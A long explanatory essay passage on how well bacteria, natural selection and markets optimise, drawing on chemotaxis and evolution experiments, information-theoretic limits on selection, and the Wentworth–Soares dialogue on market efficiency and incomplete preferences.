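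How much the lost information harms the cell is less certain, and nobody has built an ideal cell to compare with a real one. Robert Endres, a biophysicist at Imperial College London, points out in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) that bacteria may not need more information. He cites earlier work with a model fitted to experiments, in which climbing speed changed by only a few per cent across a wide range of noise levels. He also wants more detailed simulations of the cell's chemistry, because the new result relies mainly on information theory.

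### Growing on glycerol

The 2023 commenter's bacterium was making ATP, which is more a matter of chemistry than of swimming. The closest test of this is a growth experiment in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, where Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002) asked whether E. coli uses its food as well as it could.

They used a computer model of the cell's whole network of chemical reactions. The model excludes any combination of reaction rates that would break the conservation of mass or exceed the cell's capacity. Linear programming, a standard way to find the best option under constraints, then finds the combination that gives the fastest growth. They did not adjust the model to fit their results.

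On malate, a common nutrient, the cells already grew as the model predicted. On glycerol they grew much more slowly than predicted, presumably because their ancestors had never had to compete on glycerol alone. The team then kept cells growing on glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations. Their growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, close to the predicted optimum, and the population's doubling time fell from three hours to an hour and a quarter. A second population reached almost the same result by a different path, and neither improved further in another 300 generations.

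The model's "optimum" is only the best growth for a given intake of food and oxygen. The cells on malate started at this optimum, but over 500 generations they evolved to grow about a fifth faster by taking in more food and oxygen.

Each cell in the experiment used the settings it was born with rather than working out how to grow faster, and cells with better settings left more descendants. Raghunathan and Palsson, in *Scalable method to determine mutations that occur during adaptive evolution*, found that the strains evolved on glycerol had mutations in the gene for a repressor, a protein that holds back the genes for using glycerol. This doesn't prove that those mutations caused the improvement, but it is consistent with an inherited change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection can find an optimum over hundreds of generations. It is also evidence that individual cells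 have little skill, since they began with poor settings for glycerol and could not correct them.

### A person inside the bacterium

The commenter supposed that a person with a computer, placed inside a bacterium, could match or improve on its decisions. The evidence mostly supports this, though how much a person could improve on the bacterium's swimming depends on what counts as "the same information".

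If the person can see only CheA's activity, the speed limit from 2021 applies to them too, so they could climb at most one and a half to two times as fast as the cell. They would probably gain less, because the limit assumes an instant response to the slope, and anyone reading a noisy signal has to average it first. If the person can see every molecule that arrives at the surface, they could climb several times faster. The first test is fairer, because the second gives the person information that the cell has already lost.

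The decision is easy in both versions. The best estimate of the slope is a weighted average of recent readings, and mathematicians worked out in the 1940s how to find the weights. A cheap computer could apply them many times a second. The person's advantage is small in the first version because skill can't make up for having so little information.

On malate, a person with the model could not improve on the cell's use of a given intake, but they could find the same answer with a routine calculation. The cell does well here because evolution has already solved an easy problem. On glycerol, the person would see at once that the cell could grow more than twice as fast. They could easily do better than the cell if they could change how much of each enzyme it makes, but if they had to keep its inherited settings, they would have nothing to decide.

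A person who tried only to climb faster might also be solving the wrong problem. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise* (Clark and Grant, 2005) calculated which response would be best for climbing quickly and which would be best for staying near the peak. These aims conflict, because a cell with the best response for gathering around the peak in the long run would at first drift down the gradient. When the calculation included both aims, the resulting response closely matched the one that Segall and colleagues had measured. Some of what looks like poor climbing may therefore result from a response that also keeps the cell near food.

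A new receptor could fairly easily direct E. coli's swimming machinery toward a different chemical. The cell already has separate receptors for amino acids, sugars and peptides that all act on CheA, so a new one could use the rest of the chain unchanged. But the target has to be something whose concentration gradient the cell can climb, and no change of receptor will get the cell to do a different kind of task.

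### Side trades between organs

Medicine already has something like a stand-in test for the pancreas. A healthy pancreas releases insulin when blood glucose rises. Many people with type 1 diabetes, whose pancreas makes little or no insulin, use an insulin pump that a computer controls using readings from a glucose sensor. The pump keeps their glucose less steady than a healthy pancreas would. But the sensor sits under the skin, where readings lag behind the blood by several minutes, and insulin delivered there acts slowly. The pump could do worse than a healthy pancreas even if the decisions were simple, because its information and options are worse.

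The pancreas also appears in the dialogue by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that prompted the 2023 comment. Soares argued that intelligent agents who value resources will find a way to make any trade that benefits all of them, by a private deal outside the market if necessary. In his reconstruction, Wentworth replied that no such argument would make the pancreas and the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain, start trading ATP privately.

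Suppose the pancreas could give up some energy with little loss just when the thalamus was badly short of it, and the thalamus could later do the same for the pancreas. Two human traders in this position would make a deal, but organs have no way to propose one, however much both would benefit. The example is figurative, because cells make their own ATP using glucose and oxygen from the blood.

Soares agreed, and said it was no coincidence that artificial intelligence threatens human survival and pancreases do not. Wentworth still thought such systems worth studying. He said the world is full of systems that outsiders can't drain of resources but that pass up certain gains, and he hoped that lessons from bacteria and markets would carry over to humans and AI. He added that learning what humans value requires a theory of how humans actually behave, which a theory of ideal agents doesn't provide.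 Soares accepted Wentworth's description of the world but didn't think it mattered much for making AI safe.

The work on chemotaxis somewhat supports Wentworth's hope. Its speed limit gives an exact relation between information and success, and applies to anything that runs and tumbles in a shallow gradient, whether or not it behaves like an agent. But the bacterium never works out a new plan from a desired outcome, so the work explains little about how a system could do that.

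Soares is right that pancreases aren't dangerous, but a pancreas can do little except release hormones and digestive juices, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about skill.

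## Natural selection

E. coli's rule for finding food came from natural selection, a process that has no model of the world and can't look ahead. Each organism is a trial of its genome. Organisms that reproduce more leave more copies of their genes, so genes that aid reproduction become more common.

A choice here is a genome, and the outcome is how many descendants it leaves. The forward map covers everything in between, including how the genome builds a body and how that body copes with weather, parasites and rivals. The preimage of "many descendants" is the set of genomes that would reproduce well in those conditions.

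Natural selection involves "choice" only in a loose sense, because nobody picks anything. Mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, arise whether or not they would help, and selection happens only through some carriers having fewer young than others. Altair's *Draft* counts evolution as an optimiser even though its target isn't written down anywhere and the process has no centre. The target also changes with the environment. A thick coat that helps a hare survive an ice age is a burden in the warm period afterwards.

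Natural selection tests variants by their actual outcomes, such as whether a hare breeds, so it can't go wrong by relying on a flawed model. But each trial takes a whole lifetime, and almost every trial tests only a slight variant of something that already exists.

### The price of a bit

Natural selection adds information to a population only through differences in who reproduces, so the number of offspring a species can lose limits how much information selection can add. Suppose each pair has four young and the population stays the same size. On average, two of the four must fail to breed. If genes alone decided which two, selection would eliminate half the offspring and add one bit of information each generation.

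In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a general version of this limit that he first published in 1995. If each pair has N offspring, the species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits a generation in the long run. With eight offspring per pair, the limit is 2 bits. With four million eggs per pair, cod could in theory gain about 21 bits, but most cod eggs die for reasons that have little to do with their genes.

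Worden counts only information that shows in bodies or behaviour. A population that goes from half blue eyes and half brown to all blue has gained one bit. All the traits under selection share one limit on the information gained per generation, so he puts the brain's share below one bit a generation. At that rate, the roughly 80,000 human generations of the past two million years would add less than 10 kilobytes of new brain design. Worden concludes that this is very little compared with the design already in other mammals' brains.

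The geneticist Motoo Kimura had arrived at a similar rate decades earlier, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. This is essentially the choice-side measure of optimisation, with genomes as the plans.

Suppose one bacterium in 1,024 carries a better version of a gene. Without selection, that version would have one chance in 1,024 of taking over by luck, so selection that makes its spread certain contributes 10 bits. While the version spreads, the population reproduces less well than it would if every cell already had it. Biologists call this shortfall the *substitutional load*. Measured on a logarithmic scale and added up over the generations, the load is about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,024, whether the version spreads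 quickly or slowly. Selection therefore contributes 1.44 bits per unit of load.

In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960), Kimura put the genetic load at 0.199 a generation, which means that the average individual has about 18% fewer offspring than the best type. At that load, natural selection can accumulate 0.29 bits of genetic information a generation. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

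### Sex and weak selection

The physicist David MacKay argued that sexual reproduction could greatly raise the limit. In his model, as Worden describes it, each gene is either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. If each individual in a large population has 10,000 genes set at random, the average individual has 5,000 good genes. If the less fit half of the population then dies, the survivors average about 5,040.

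Without sex, the survivors' offspring are near-copies of their parents. The differences between them soon run out, and progress falls to about one bit a generation because only new mutations can supply more variation. Sex shuffles the genes into new combinations each generation, so there is always a fitter half of the offspring to keep, and a genome of G bits gains on the order of √G bits a generation. Worden calculates that this would be up to 10,000 bits a generation for humans and considers that figure absurd.

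His main objection is that the benefits of good genes don't simply add up. If a cell needs a chain of chemical reactions, one broken enzyme stops the whole chain, however good the others are. This objection is strong for enzymes and eyes but weaker for traits such as height, which depend on thousands of genes with small effects that roughly add up.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general limit that explains much of the disagreement. In a sexual species, producing the next N individuals takes 2N draws of a parent from the current population. Selection biases each draw towards fitter parents. If C is the number of bits by which a biased draw differs from a random one, then:

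information gained per generation ≤ 2 × N × C

For an asexual species, the 2 becomes a 1. Information here means the difference, in bits, between what the population is likely to become with selection and without it.

Suppose half the population has 20% more offspring than average and the other half has 20% fewer. Then:

C = ½ × 1.2 × log₂ 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.03

With 10,000 individuals, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits a generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome, about 6 × 10⁸ bits, in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

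Strong selection is wasteful because much of its effect goes into how fast a gene spreads, which doesn't change where the population ends up. If only one of 1,024 individuals, the carrier of a new gene, may breed, C is 10 bits and the population gains 10 bits of information, one for each bit of C. When selection on each gene is weak, the population can gain up to N bits for each bit of C. The older limits were much lower because they came from models that ignored chance, where this advantage doesn't appear.

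In one of the team's simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 genes each, and the good version of any gene raised fitness by only 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits of information against constant mutation, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, and C averaged 0.0012 bits.

The 600 bits are an upper limit, and nobody knows how close real species come to it. The four results are also for slightly different quantities, which explains part of the gap between 0.29 and 10,000.

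### Twelve flasks of E. coli

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put almost identical E. coli into twelve flasks. Each day someone moves 1% of each population into fresh food, which allows six or seven generations before the next move. All twelve populations improved, and by 50,000 generations they were on average about 70% fitter than their ancestor in direct competition.

Selection controls a result that appears in all twelve flasks of Lenski's E. coli experiment. Hledík and colleagues define genetic information similarly, so that a stretch of DNA contains less information the more differently it could have turned out under the same conditions. By this standard, the experiment's most famous result, the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, owed a good deal to luck, because it evolved in only one flask.

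The food contains a little glucose and a lot of citrate, which E. coli normally can't take in when oxygen is present. For about 31,500 generations, or roughly fifteen years, none of the populations used the citrate. Then cells in one flask began to use it, and that population grew several times larger. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by 70,000 generations.

The laboratory regularfreezes samples, so Zachary Blount, a student of Lenski's, could revive ancestors from different stages and let them evolve again. Trillions of cells from the first 15,000 generations produced no citrate users, but cells from after about 20,000 generations occasionally did, so something in the intervening generations had made the change easier. The decisive mutation duplicated a piece of DNA, placing a gene that brings in citrate next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. The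 first citrate users grew poorly on citrate, and later mutations improved their growth.

The early mutations can't have spread because they would one day help with citrate. They must have been useful for something else, or lucky.

Each flask produces roughly 5 × 10⁸ new cells a day, and a given letter of DNA changes about once in 10¹⁰ copyings, so a particular one-letter change appears about every three weeks. If an improvement needs two particular changes and either one alone is fatal, both must occur in the same cell division. The average wait for that is around 500 million years.

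The citrate result is a milder case. In 2016 a group led by Scott Minnich at the University of Idaho gave E. coli citrate and very little else, and dozens of strains began to use it within about 100 generations. In Lenski's flasks, a slight ability to use citrate gave a cell little advantage, because growing fast on the glucose mattered most. The long delay therefore reflects the selection pressures in the flasks as much as the improbability of the mutations.

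Natural selection may fail to reach a fitter form even when every step towards it is an improvement. Theorists have constructed cases in which the route is so long that no population could finish it in a realistic time.

### The nerve that goes the wrong way

In mammals, one of the nerves to the voice box runs down from the head into the chest, loops under the large artery that leaves the heart, and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long, although the nerve passes close to the voice box on the way down.

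In fish, the nerve corresponding to the human recurrent laryngeal nerve runs directly to the gills, passing behind an artery. As the descendants of early fish evolved necks, the heart moved down into the chest and the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each step required only a slightly longer nerve, whereas moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would mean changing how the two form in the early embryo, and an embryo with half of that change would probably be worse off. Fewer than one person in a hundred has a direct nerve on the right side, almost always because an artery there is in the wrong place.

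An anatomist could correct the path of a giraffe's nerve on a drawing with one pencil stroke. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky notes that which solutions lie close together differs between a human and selection among strands of DNA. An architect moving a staircase can also draw the house without stairs for a while, because nobody has to live in the drawing, whereas every ancestor of the giraffe had to survive with the nerves it had.

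Populations sometimes cross fitness valleys. In a small population, a slightly harmful mutation can become common by luck and stay long enough for a second mutation to make it useful. But nothing steers the population towards the far side, and most harmful mutations disappear.

### Weak, slow and still ahead in places

Yudkowsky groups selection with intelligence because his measure in bits applies to both. Selection also meets his test for an optimiser because its results are easier to predict than its steps, as with a driver who takes a different route to the airport each time. If a hospital relies on one antibiotic, a microbiologist can confidently predict that resistant bacteria will appear without knowing which mutation will protect them.

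Yudkowsky thinks that natural selection is a very poor optimiser compared with a human. His *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) repeats a remark by the biologist Cynthia Kenyon that a graduate student can do in an hour what evolution couldn't do in a billion years. By his count, evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only three times in 3.85 billion years. The same post puts the rate of selection among mammals at roughly one bit a generation.

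Yudkowsky also tried to calculate how much meaningful information the human genome could hold. Copying errors change about one DNA letter in 10⁸ each generation, so if selection can remove only about one error at a time, it can protect about 10⁸ letters. At two bits per letter, that is 25 megabytes. A later summary that he helped to write, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, acknowledges that computer simulations did not support this result, but says that some limit is still probable. The work of Hledík and colleagues suggests that the result failed because a limit of this kind holds when selection on each letter is strong, but a population can maintain far more information through weak selection on many letters.

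Even with this correction, the argument that natural selection is slow still holds. At 600 bits a generation, selection in humans would still take 25 years to add those bits. Selection at any speed would also have failed to straighten the giraffe's laryngeal nerve.

Natural selection is hard to call feeble, because engineers still can't match some of its products. An E. coli cell can build a complete working copy of itself in about an hour from sugar, ammonia and a few salts, and no factory comes close to that. Selection could still be inefficient, since it had billions of years and astronomical numbers of organisms to work with, but these results show that a search with no understanding can produce things that people don't yet know how to design.

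The stand-in test therefore gives a mixed result. A geneticist who wanted E. coli to use citrate could attach the right gene to the right switch in a few weeks. But if the same geneticist edited a wild hare to make it leave more descendants, it would probably leave fewer, because nobody can predict how most changes to a genome will affect an animal's life.

Anyone who controls which individuals breed can easily turn the process to other targets. Farmers have used it to get more milk from cows and more wool from sheep. Chemists do much the same with enzymes by mutating the gene, keeping the variants that work best and repeating. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this method, called directed evolution.

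### Brains with ends of their own

A brain can find a good choice without anyone dying. Selection might need hundreds of generations and many deaths to give a species an inborn disgust for one poisonous berry, but a child can learn to avoid it from a single sentence. Krakauer (2011) argues in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* that learning and inference can overcome the limit on how fast information passes from the environment into the genome, although the complexity of the environment still limits what behaviour can achieve.

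Some brains can also predict the results of actions they have never tried. A person planning to cross a river can imagine a raft, realise that it would sink and think of a better one before building anything. This is a search for the preimage of an outcome, and it can pass through successive bad designs that would have stopped natural selection.

Natural selection favoured brains with desires that tended to lead to surviving children, such as desires for sugar, sex, status and the company of friends. A brain that works back from outcomes to choices can therefore start from one of these outcomes instead of reproduction. Selection didn't have to make people want as many descendants as possible, and few people do.

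Some of the mismatch comes from mistaken signals. People enjoy artificial sweeteners for much the same reason that E. coli swims towards a chemical it can't digest. Contraception is different, because the people who use it know that sex can lead to children and use that knowledge to prevent it. In more than half the world's countries, women now have too few children on average to replace the population.

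There are more than eight billion people, so human brains have so far been very successful at helping people reproduce. Selection also continues. If the desire for a large family is partly heritable, it should become more common, because people who have it leave more descendants. This would take many generations, though, and fewer than three have passed since the contraceptive pill went on sale.

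## Markets and the traders in them

Like natural selection, a market produces results that nobody planned. Bakers, millers and shoppers together determine how much bread a city gets and who eats it, without any of them needing to know the whole arrangement. But traders, unlike genes, can think ahead, so the ability to work back from outcomes to choices might belong to the market as a whole or to the individual traders.

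For a whole market, a choice is a set of trades, and the outcome is who ends up with what. Much of the dialogue between Wentworth and Soares is about whether a market behaves like a single agent.

### Two kinds of efficiency

Suppose a system that owns peppers and mushrooms refuses to give up one mushroom for one pepper. Wentworth says it should then agree to give up one pepper for two mushrooms. Making both trades would leave it with the same number of peppers and one more mushroom, so a system that refuses both misses out on the extra mushroom.

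A system is *weakly efficient* if no series of trades can drain resources from it. It is *strongly efficient* if it also never passes up a certain gain. A safe that nobody can open is weakly efficient, since it never trades at all, but it misses every gain on offer. (Finance has its own "weak" and "strong" forms of market efficiency, which concern how much information prices reflect.)

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves someone paying for something they could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This person will pay a little for each swap, and so can end up with the item they started with and less money.

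Wentworth expects most systems that control valuable resources to be weakly efficient, because competitors would soon take the resources of any that weren't. He sees no equally strong pressure towards strong efficiency, and he thinks a group of agents generally isn't strongly efficient even when every member is.

### What the price leaves out

The dialogue supports this with a market of two traders. Alice values a stock of p peppers and m mushrooms at log p + ½ log m, so she cares more about peppers. Bob values the same stock at ½ log p + log m. The market price is three peppers for one mushroom.

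At a price of three peppers per mushroom, Alice and Bob each stop trading when one more mushroom is worth as much to them as three more peppers. If m and p are the numbers of mushrooms and peppers a trader holds, this means 1/(2m) = 3/p for Alice, so she holds six peppers per mushroom. For Bob, 1/m = 3/(2p), so he holds 1.5 peppers per mushroom.

The dialogue gives these two ratios the wrong way round. With the published holdings, Alice would trade a mushroom for 0.75 peppers and Bob would give up to 12 for one, so they would still be trading and the price could not have settled at three.

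The example works with corrected holdings and a different offer. Suppose one trader owns 20,000 mushrooms and the matching number of peppers, while the other owns next to nothing. An outsider offers the market some peppers for 10,000 of its mushrooms, and the rich trader in effect decides whether to accept. The table shows the change in that trader's valuation, using base-ten logarithms.

| | Alice is rich | Bob is rich |
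|---|---|---|
| Peppers owned | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| Mushrooms owned | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Offer of 60,000 peppers | log 1.5 − ½ log 2 = +0.026 | ½ log 3 − log 2 = −0.062 |
| Offer of 25,000 peppers | −0.068 | −0.169 |

Alice accepts 60,000 peppers and Bob refuses them, although the price is the same in both cases. The published offer of 25,000 peppers comes to 2.5 per mushroom, which is below the market price, so both refuse it and it can't be used to tell them apart.

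A price describes only the next small trade. It doesn't show how quickly a trader becomes less willing to sell. Alice would sell half her mushrooms for about 49,700 peppers, but Bob would want 90,000.

The two cases also differ in how many peppers the market owns, so someone could object that the total explains the difference. Anyone who knew both the price and the totals could even work out how Alice and Bob had divided the goods. Comparing them with a third trader, Carol, rules out this explanation. Carol values a stock at log p + log m, and at the same price she holds three peppers per mushroom. If she owns 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she will accept 64,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Alice and Bob could own the same totals between them at the same price, with Alice holding 40,000 of the peppers and a third of the mushrooms. They would refuse the offer Carol accepts, because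 they would need about 68,000 peppers to share the deal without leaving either of them worse off.

Soares accepted that the market's choices depend on who owns what. He said he had claimed only that an onlooker can't outguess a good enough optimiser, not that every system an onlooker can't outguess is an optimiser. He added that a market's preferences can reasonably depend on whether the peppers go to Alice or to Bob. An observer who records only the totals leaves out this part of the outcome, so the market will look as if it had a hidden state.

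### Gains that a group refuses

Wentworth then offered two trades that specify what each trader gains or loses. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second. Together, the trades would have given Alice two extra peppers and left Bob where he started, so the market has passed up a guaranteed gain, even though nobody can drain it.

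Soares replied that if Alice and Bob were clever and wanted peppers, they would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off.

Wentworth doubted that any rule could determine which joint gains a group should pursue. Since utility scales are arbitrary, adding Alice's utility to Bob's is meaningless. Soares agreed that utilities alone can't determine this, and said the group also needs some idea of what its members consider fair. One candidate for a fair deal would leave each person halfway between their best and worst possible results, and rescaling the utilities doesn't change which deal that is.

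A side payment isn't always necessary. Suppose Alice and Bob aren't allowed to trade with each other, and a coin toss decides whether the market is offered a deal that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the reverse. If they promise beforehand to accept either deal, each expects to gain about half a million dollars. Once the coin has landed, the loser could save a dollar by breaking the promise. Soares expects agents with a better decision theory to keep it anyway, because they choose by asking which policy would have served them best. Ordinary people could bind themselves to the promise by signing a contract.

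A pancreas can't sign a contract, as Wentworth pointed out, and most real groups fall somewhere between that case and traders who can contract freely. Two neighbours may each hide what a strip of land is worth to them, hoping for a better price, and so miss a sale that would have suited both. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when valuations are private and it isn't certain in advance that a sale makes sense, no voluntary arrangement can secure every worthwhile deal without outside subsidy. Being clever and wanting more goods therefore don't guarantee that a group will be strongly efficient, since its members also have to be able to trust each other's claims.

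### The pizza contract

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that nobody can exploit a market of utility-maximising traders, even though the market itself maximises no utility function. Soares persuaded him to reconsider, and four years after that post, Wentworth and David Lorell retracted part of the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*.

Their example has two people sharing a pizza. Offers of other toppings arrive at random, and either person can veto a swap.

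| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

The pair's preferences are *incomplete*, which means for some options they neither prefer one to the other nor consider them equally good. No utility function can describe these preferences. If "no preference" meant "equal utility", anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, so those two would have equal utility as well, even though the pair prefers one of them to the other.

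A contract can improve on the vetoes. John agrees not to veto some moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto some moves from anchovy to pepperoni. Either might lose if he conceded more often than the other, so they choose the probability of each concession to keep the total amount of anchovy the same. Suppose the contract turns mushroom into anchovy on 10 evenings out of 100, and anchovy into pepperoni on another 10. They eat anchovy as often as before, with 10 fewer evenings of mushroom and 10 more of pepperoni, and each gains an average of 0.1 units of utility per evening.

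Wentworth and Lorell argue that any group with gaps like these has a reason to sign such contracts until the gaps are gone, at which point it acts like a single utility maximiser. They list several weaknesses in the argument. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers. It also assumes that they plan ahead when signing the contract but never while trading, even though they might want to accept a bad pizza to swap it later for a good one.

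Most economists deny that a single utility function can represent a real market. *Why Not Subagents?* challenges this view on the grounds that anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge for the service. Banks and insurers do get rich this way to some extent. But contracts cost money to write and enforce, people hide what they want, and nobody will pursue a gain too small to cover these costs. A market can therefore fall short of strong efficiency for a very long time even if nobody has overlooked an easy profit.

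### Gaps without losses

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that gaps in preferences must leave an agent worse off. *There are no coherence theorems* examines the theorems that writers on AI safety cite to claim that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will choose a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse in some respect and better in none. Thornley finds that none of them establishes this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows only that preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy four conditions. One of these is completeness, which rules out gaps, but the theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies.

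Thornley's example of a gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may be unable to rank them, and may still be unable to when a dollar is added to the egg. If the two had been equal in value, the dollar would have broken the tie.

A person with this gap might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But their preferences don't force them to make the second swap, and they can avoid it by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never requires them to act against a preference, as long as their preferences contain no inconsistent chains, they know what offers are coming, and they can work out what they would do later.

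The pizza example has the opposite problem, since the pair misses a gain. Thornley replied that this happens because the pair vetoes trades without considering later offers. Someone who can't rank anchovy against the other two toppings, but knows they will be able to swap it for pepperoni, can accept anchovy now and end up with pepperoni.

Wentworth objected that people seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that they could treat accepting anchovy as a gamble, with a known chance of pepperoni later, and compare that gamble with keeping the mushroom. If the pepperoni never comes, the person has been unlucky but hasn't followed a dominated strategy. Wentworth also suspected that the policy gradually fills in the gaps, because every past refusal rules out some future choices. Thornley granted this, but said that it might take a very long time and a very wide range of offers.

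Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes two properties that closely match weak and strong efficiency. An *unexploitable* agent can't be forced into a sure loss, and an *opportunistic* one never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. Petersen derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences can have both properties by comparing whole plans instead of single trades.

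*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues for completeness without using money pumps. It relies on two principles about gambles. Roughly, the first is that a gamble is better if it is better for everyone concerned, and the second is that a gamble can be better than an alternative only if at least one of its possible results is better than one of the alternative's. Soares's million-dollar promise brings these principles into conflict. It is a better gamble for both Alice and Bob, but neither of its two results is better for both of them than no deal. If "better" requires everyone to agree, the first principle implies that the promise is better than no deal, and the second implies that it can't be. Ranking the results completely, for example by total dollars, removes the conflict. One can also leave the ranking incomplete and give up one of the principles, and the paper concedes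 that it seems backwards for rules about gambles to determine how outcomes compare.

On the whole, Thornley seems right about what the theorems prove, and Wentworth and Lorell seem right about groups whose members can each veto a change. A stock exchange is such a group, because no trader has to sell at a loss so that someone else gets a better deal. Its traders have reasons to fill the gaps in the group's preferences by contract, but the exchange doesn't have to become an agent with one overall goal, and it can be very hard to exploit without being one.

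### Traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs traded in a *double auction*, where buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. The only restriction was that buyers could not pay more than the goods were worth to them and sellers could not accept less than their costs. With this restriction, the markets achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

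A small example helps explain the result. Two buyers value a loaf at 10 and 6 coins, and two bakers can make one for 2 and 8 coins. The largest possible gain from trade is 8 coins, when the buyer who values the loaf at 10 buys from the baker who can make it for 2, and the other two don't trade. Buyers and bakers meet in random pairs. Each buyer bids any amount up to their value, and each baker asks for any amount between their cost and 10 coins.

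The traders bid at random, without any reasoning. The keener buyer and the cheaper baker can agree over the widest range of prices, so they often trade with each other. They are the first to deal 60% of the time, for a total gain of 8. Otherwise the keener buyer trades with the more expensive baker and the other two also trade, for a total gain of 6. The average gain is 7.2, or 90% of the maximum.

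Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure rather than from the traders' motives or intelligence. According to LiCalzi et al., the more daring version of this inference is that a market can compensate for its traders' cognitive limits.

Later critics attacked the rule that kept Gode and Sunder's "zero-intelligence" trading programs from trading at a loss. Gode and Sunder treated the rule as a discipline that the market imposes, but no real market stops a buyer from paying more than something is worth to her. She needs some sense to refuse, so the programs were not as stupid as their name suggests. The critics also argued that prices in the simulations do not, by any reasonable measure, settle near the level economic theory predicts, as had been claimed.

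The efficiency is also less surprising than it first appears. If nobody accepts a losing deal, trades don't affect bystanders, and people can keep trading, they must eventually run out of deals that benefit everyone involved. That would be true under almost any market rules, so the double auction in particular explains less of the efficiency, though this doesn't make the experiment wrong.

### Where the choosing happens

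Each random bidder began with the most important fact, what the goods were worth to it. The auction did the easy part, combining these facts. Someone who could see all four numbers in the bread market would immediately pair 10 with 2 and beat the random bidders.

The stand-in test is difficult to apply to a market because the market's information is spread across many people. An outsider who knew everything they know would find the calculation fairly easy, but one who could see only prices would have little to work with. Central planners have faced the same difficulty with whole economies.

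Unlike loaves, shares have a value that nobody knows at the start. The value of a mining company depends on how much copper it will dig up and what copper will cost in ten years. If traders bid at random around mistaken valuations, the shares would go to the people whose mistakes were most optimistic. For the price to be accurate, somebody has to study the mine, and here the traders make the choices. The market pays those who study it well and combines their separate conclusions into one price.

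A market also changes targets easily, because it works towards whatever people will pay for. In 1995 the United States began to limit the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit, and let their owners trade permits. Power companies had already found cheap coal in their search for profit, and they now found cheap ways to cut sulphur for the same reason. But a market can only work towards a target that somebody can measure, or at least charge for.

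### Professionals against the index

For a single trader, the choices are orders to buy and sell, and the outcome is the value of the account at a later date. The 2023 commenter did not expect to improve on a successful hedge fund trader's choices.

An ordinary saver can, however, do better than most professional fund managers by buying an index fund, which holds every share in a published list in proportion to the size of the company. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500 list of large American companies, regularly counts how many *active* funds (those whose managers pick investments) trail their index. According to *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), 67% of active funds that invest in large American companies trailed their index in the first half of 2026. In 2025 the figure was 79%.

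One year's results can make a whole style of investing look better or worse than it is, so longer periods are a better guide. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*, also calculated how the funds would have performed without their fees. The table gives the share of funds that trailed their index over the ten years to December 2025.

| | Before fees | After fees |
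|---|---|---|
| Share funds open to the public | 71% | 87% |
| Share accounts for institutions | 72% | 80% |
| Bond funds open to the public | 38% | 73% |
| Bond accounts for institutions | 42% | 50% |

Most bond managers beat their index before fees, but fees erased the advantage in many of the public funds. Most share managers were behind their index even before fees, so fees can't explain their results.

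The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) announced a study by the finance professors Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley that objects to three of the choices behind these figures. The scorecards count every fund that closes as a failure, give a tiny fund the same weight as a huge one, and compare real funds with an index that has no running costs. When the professors changed all three, 43% of the money in American share funds beat the alternative over the five years to 2024, compared with 15% of funds on the scorecard.

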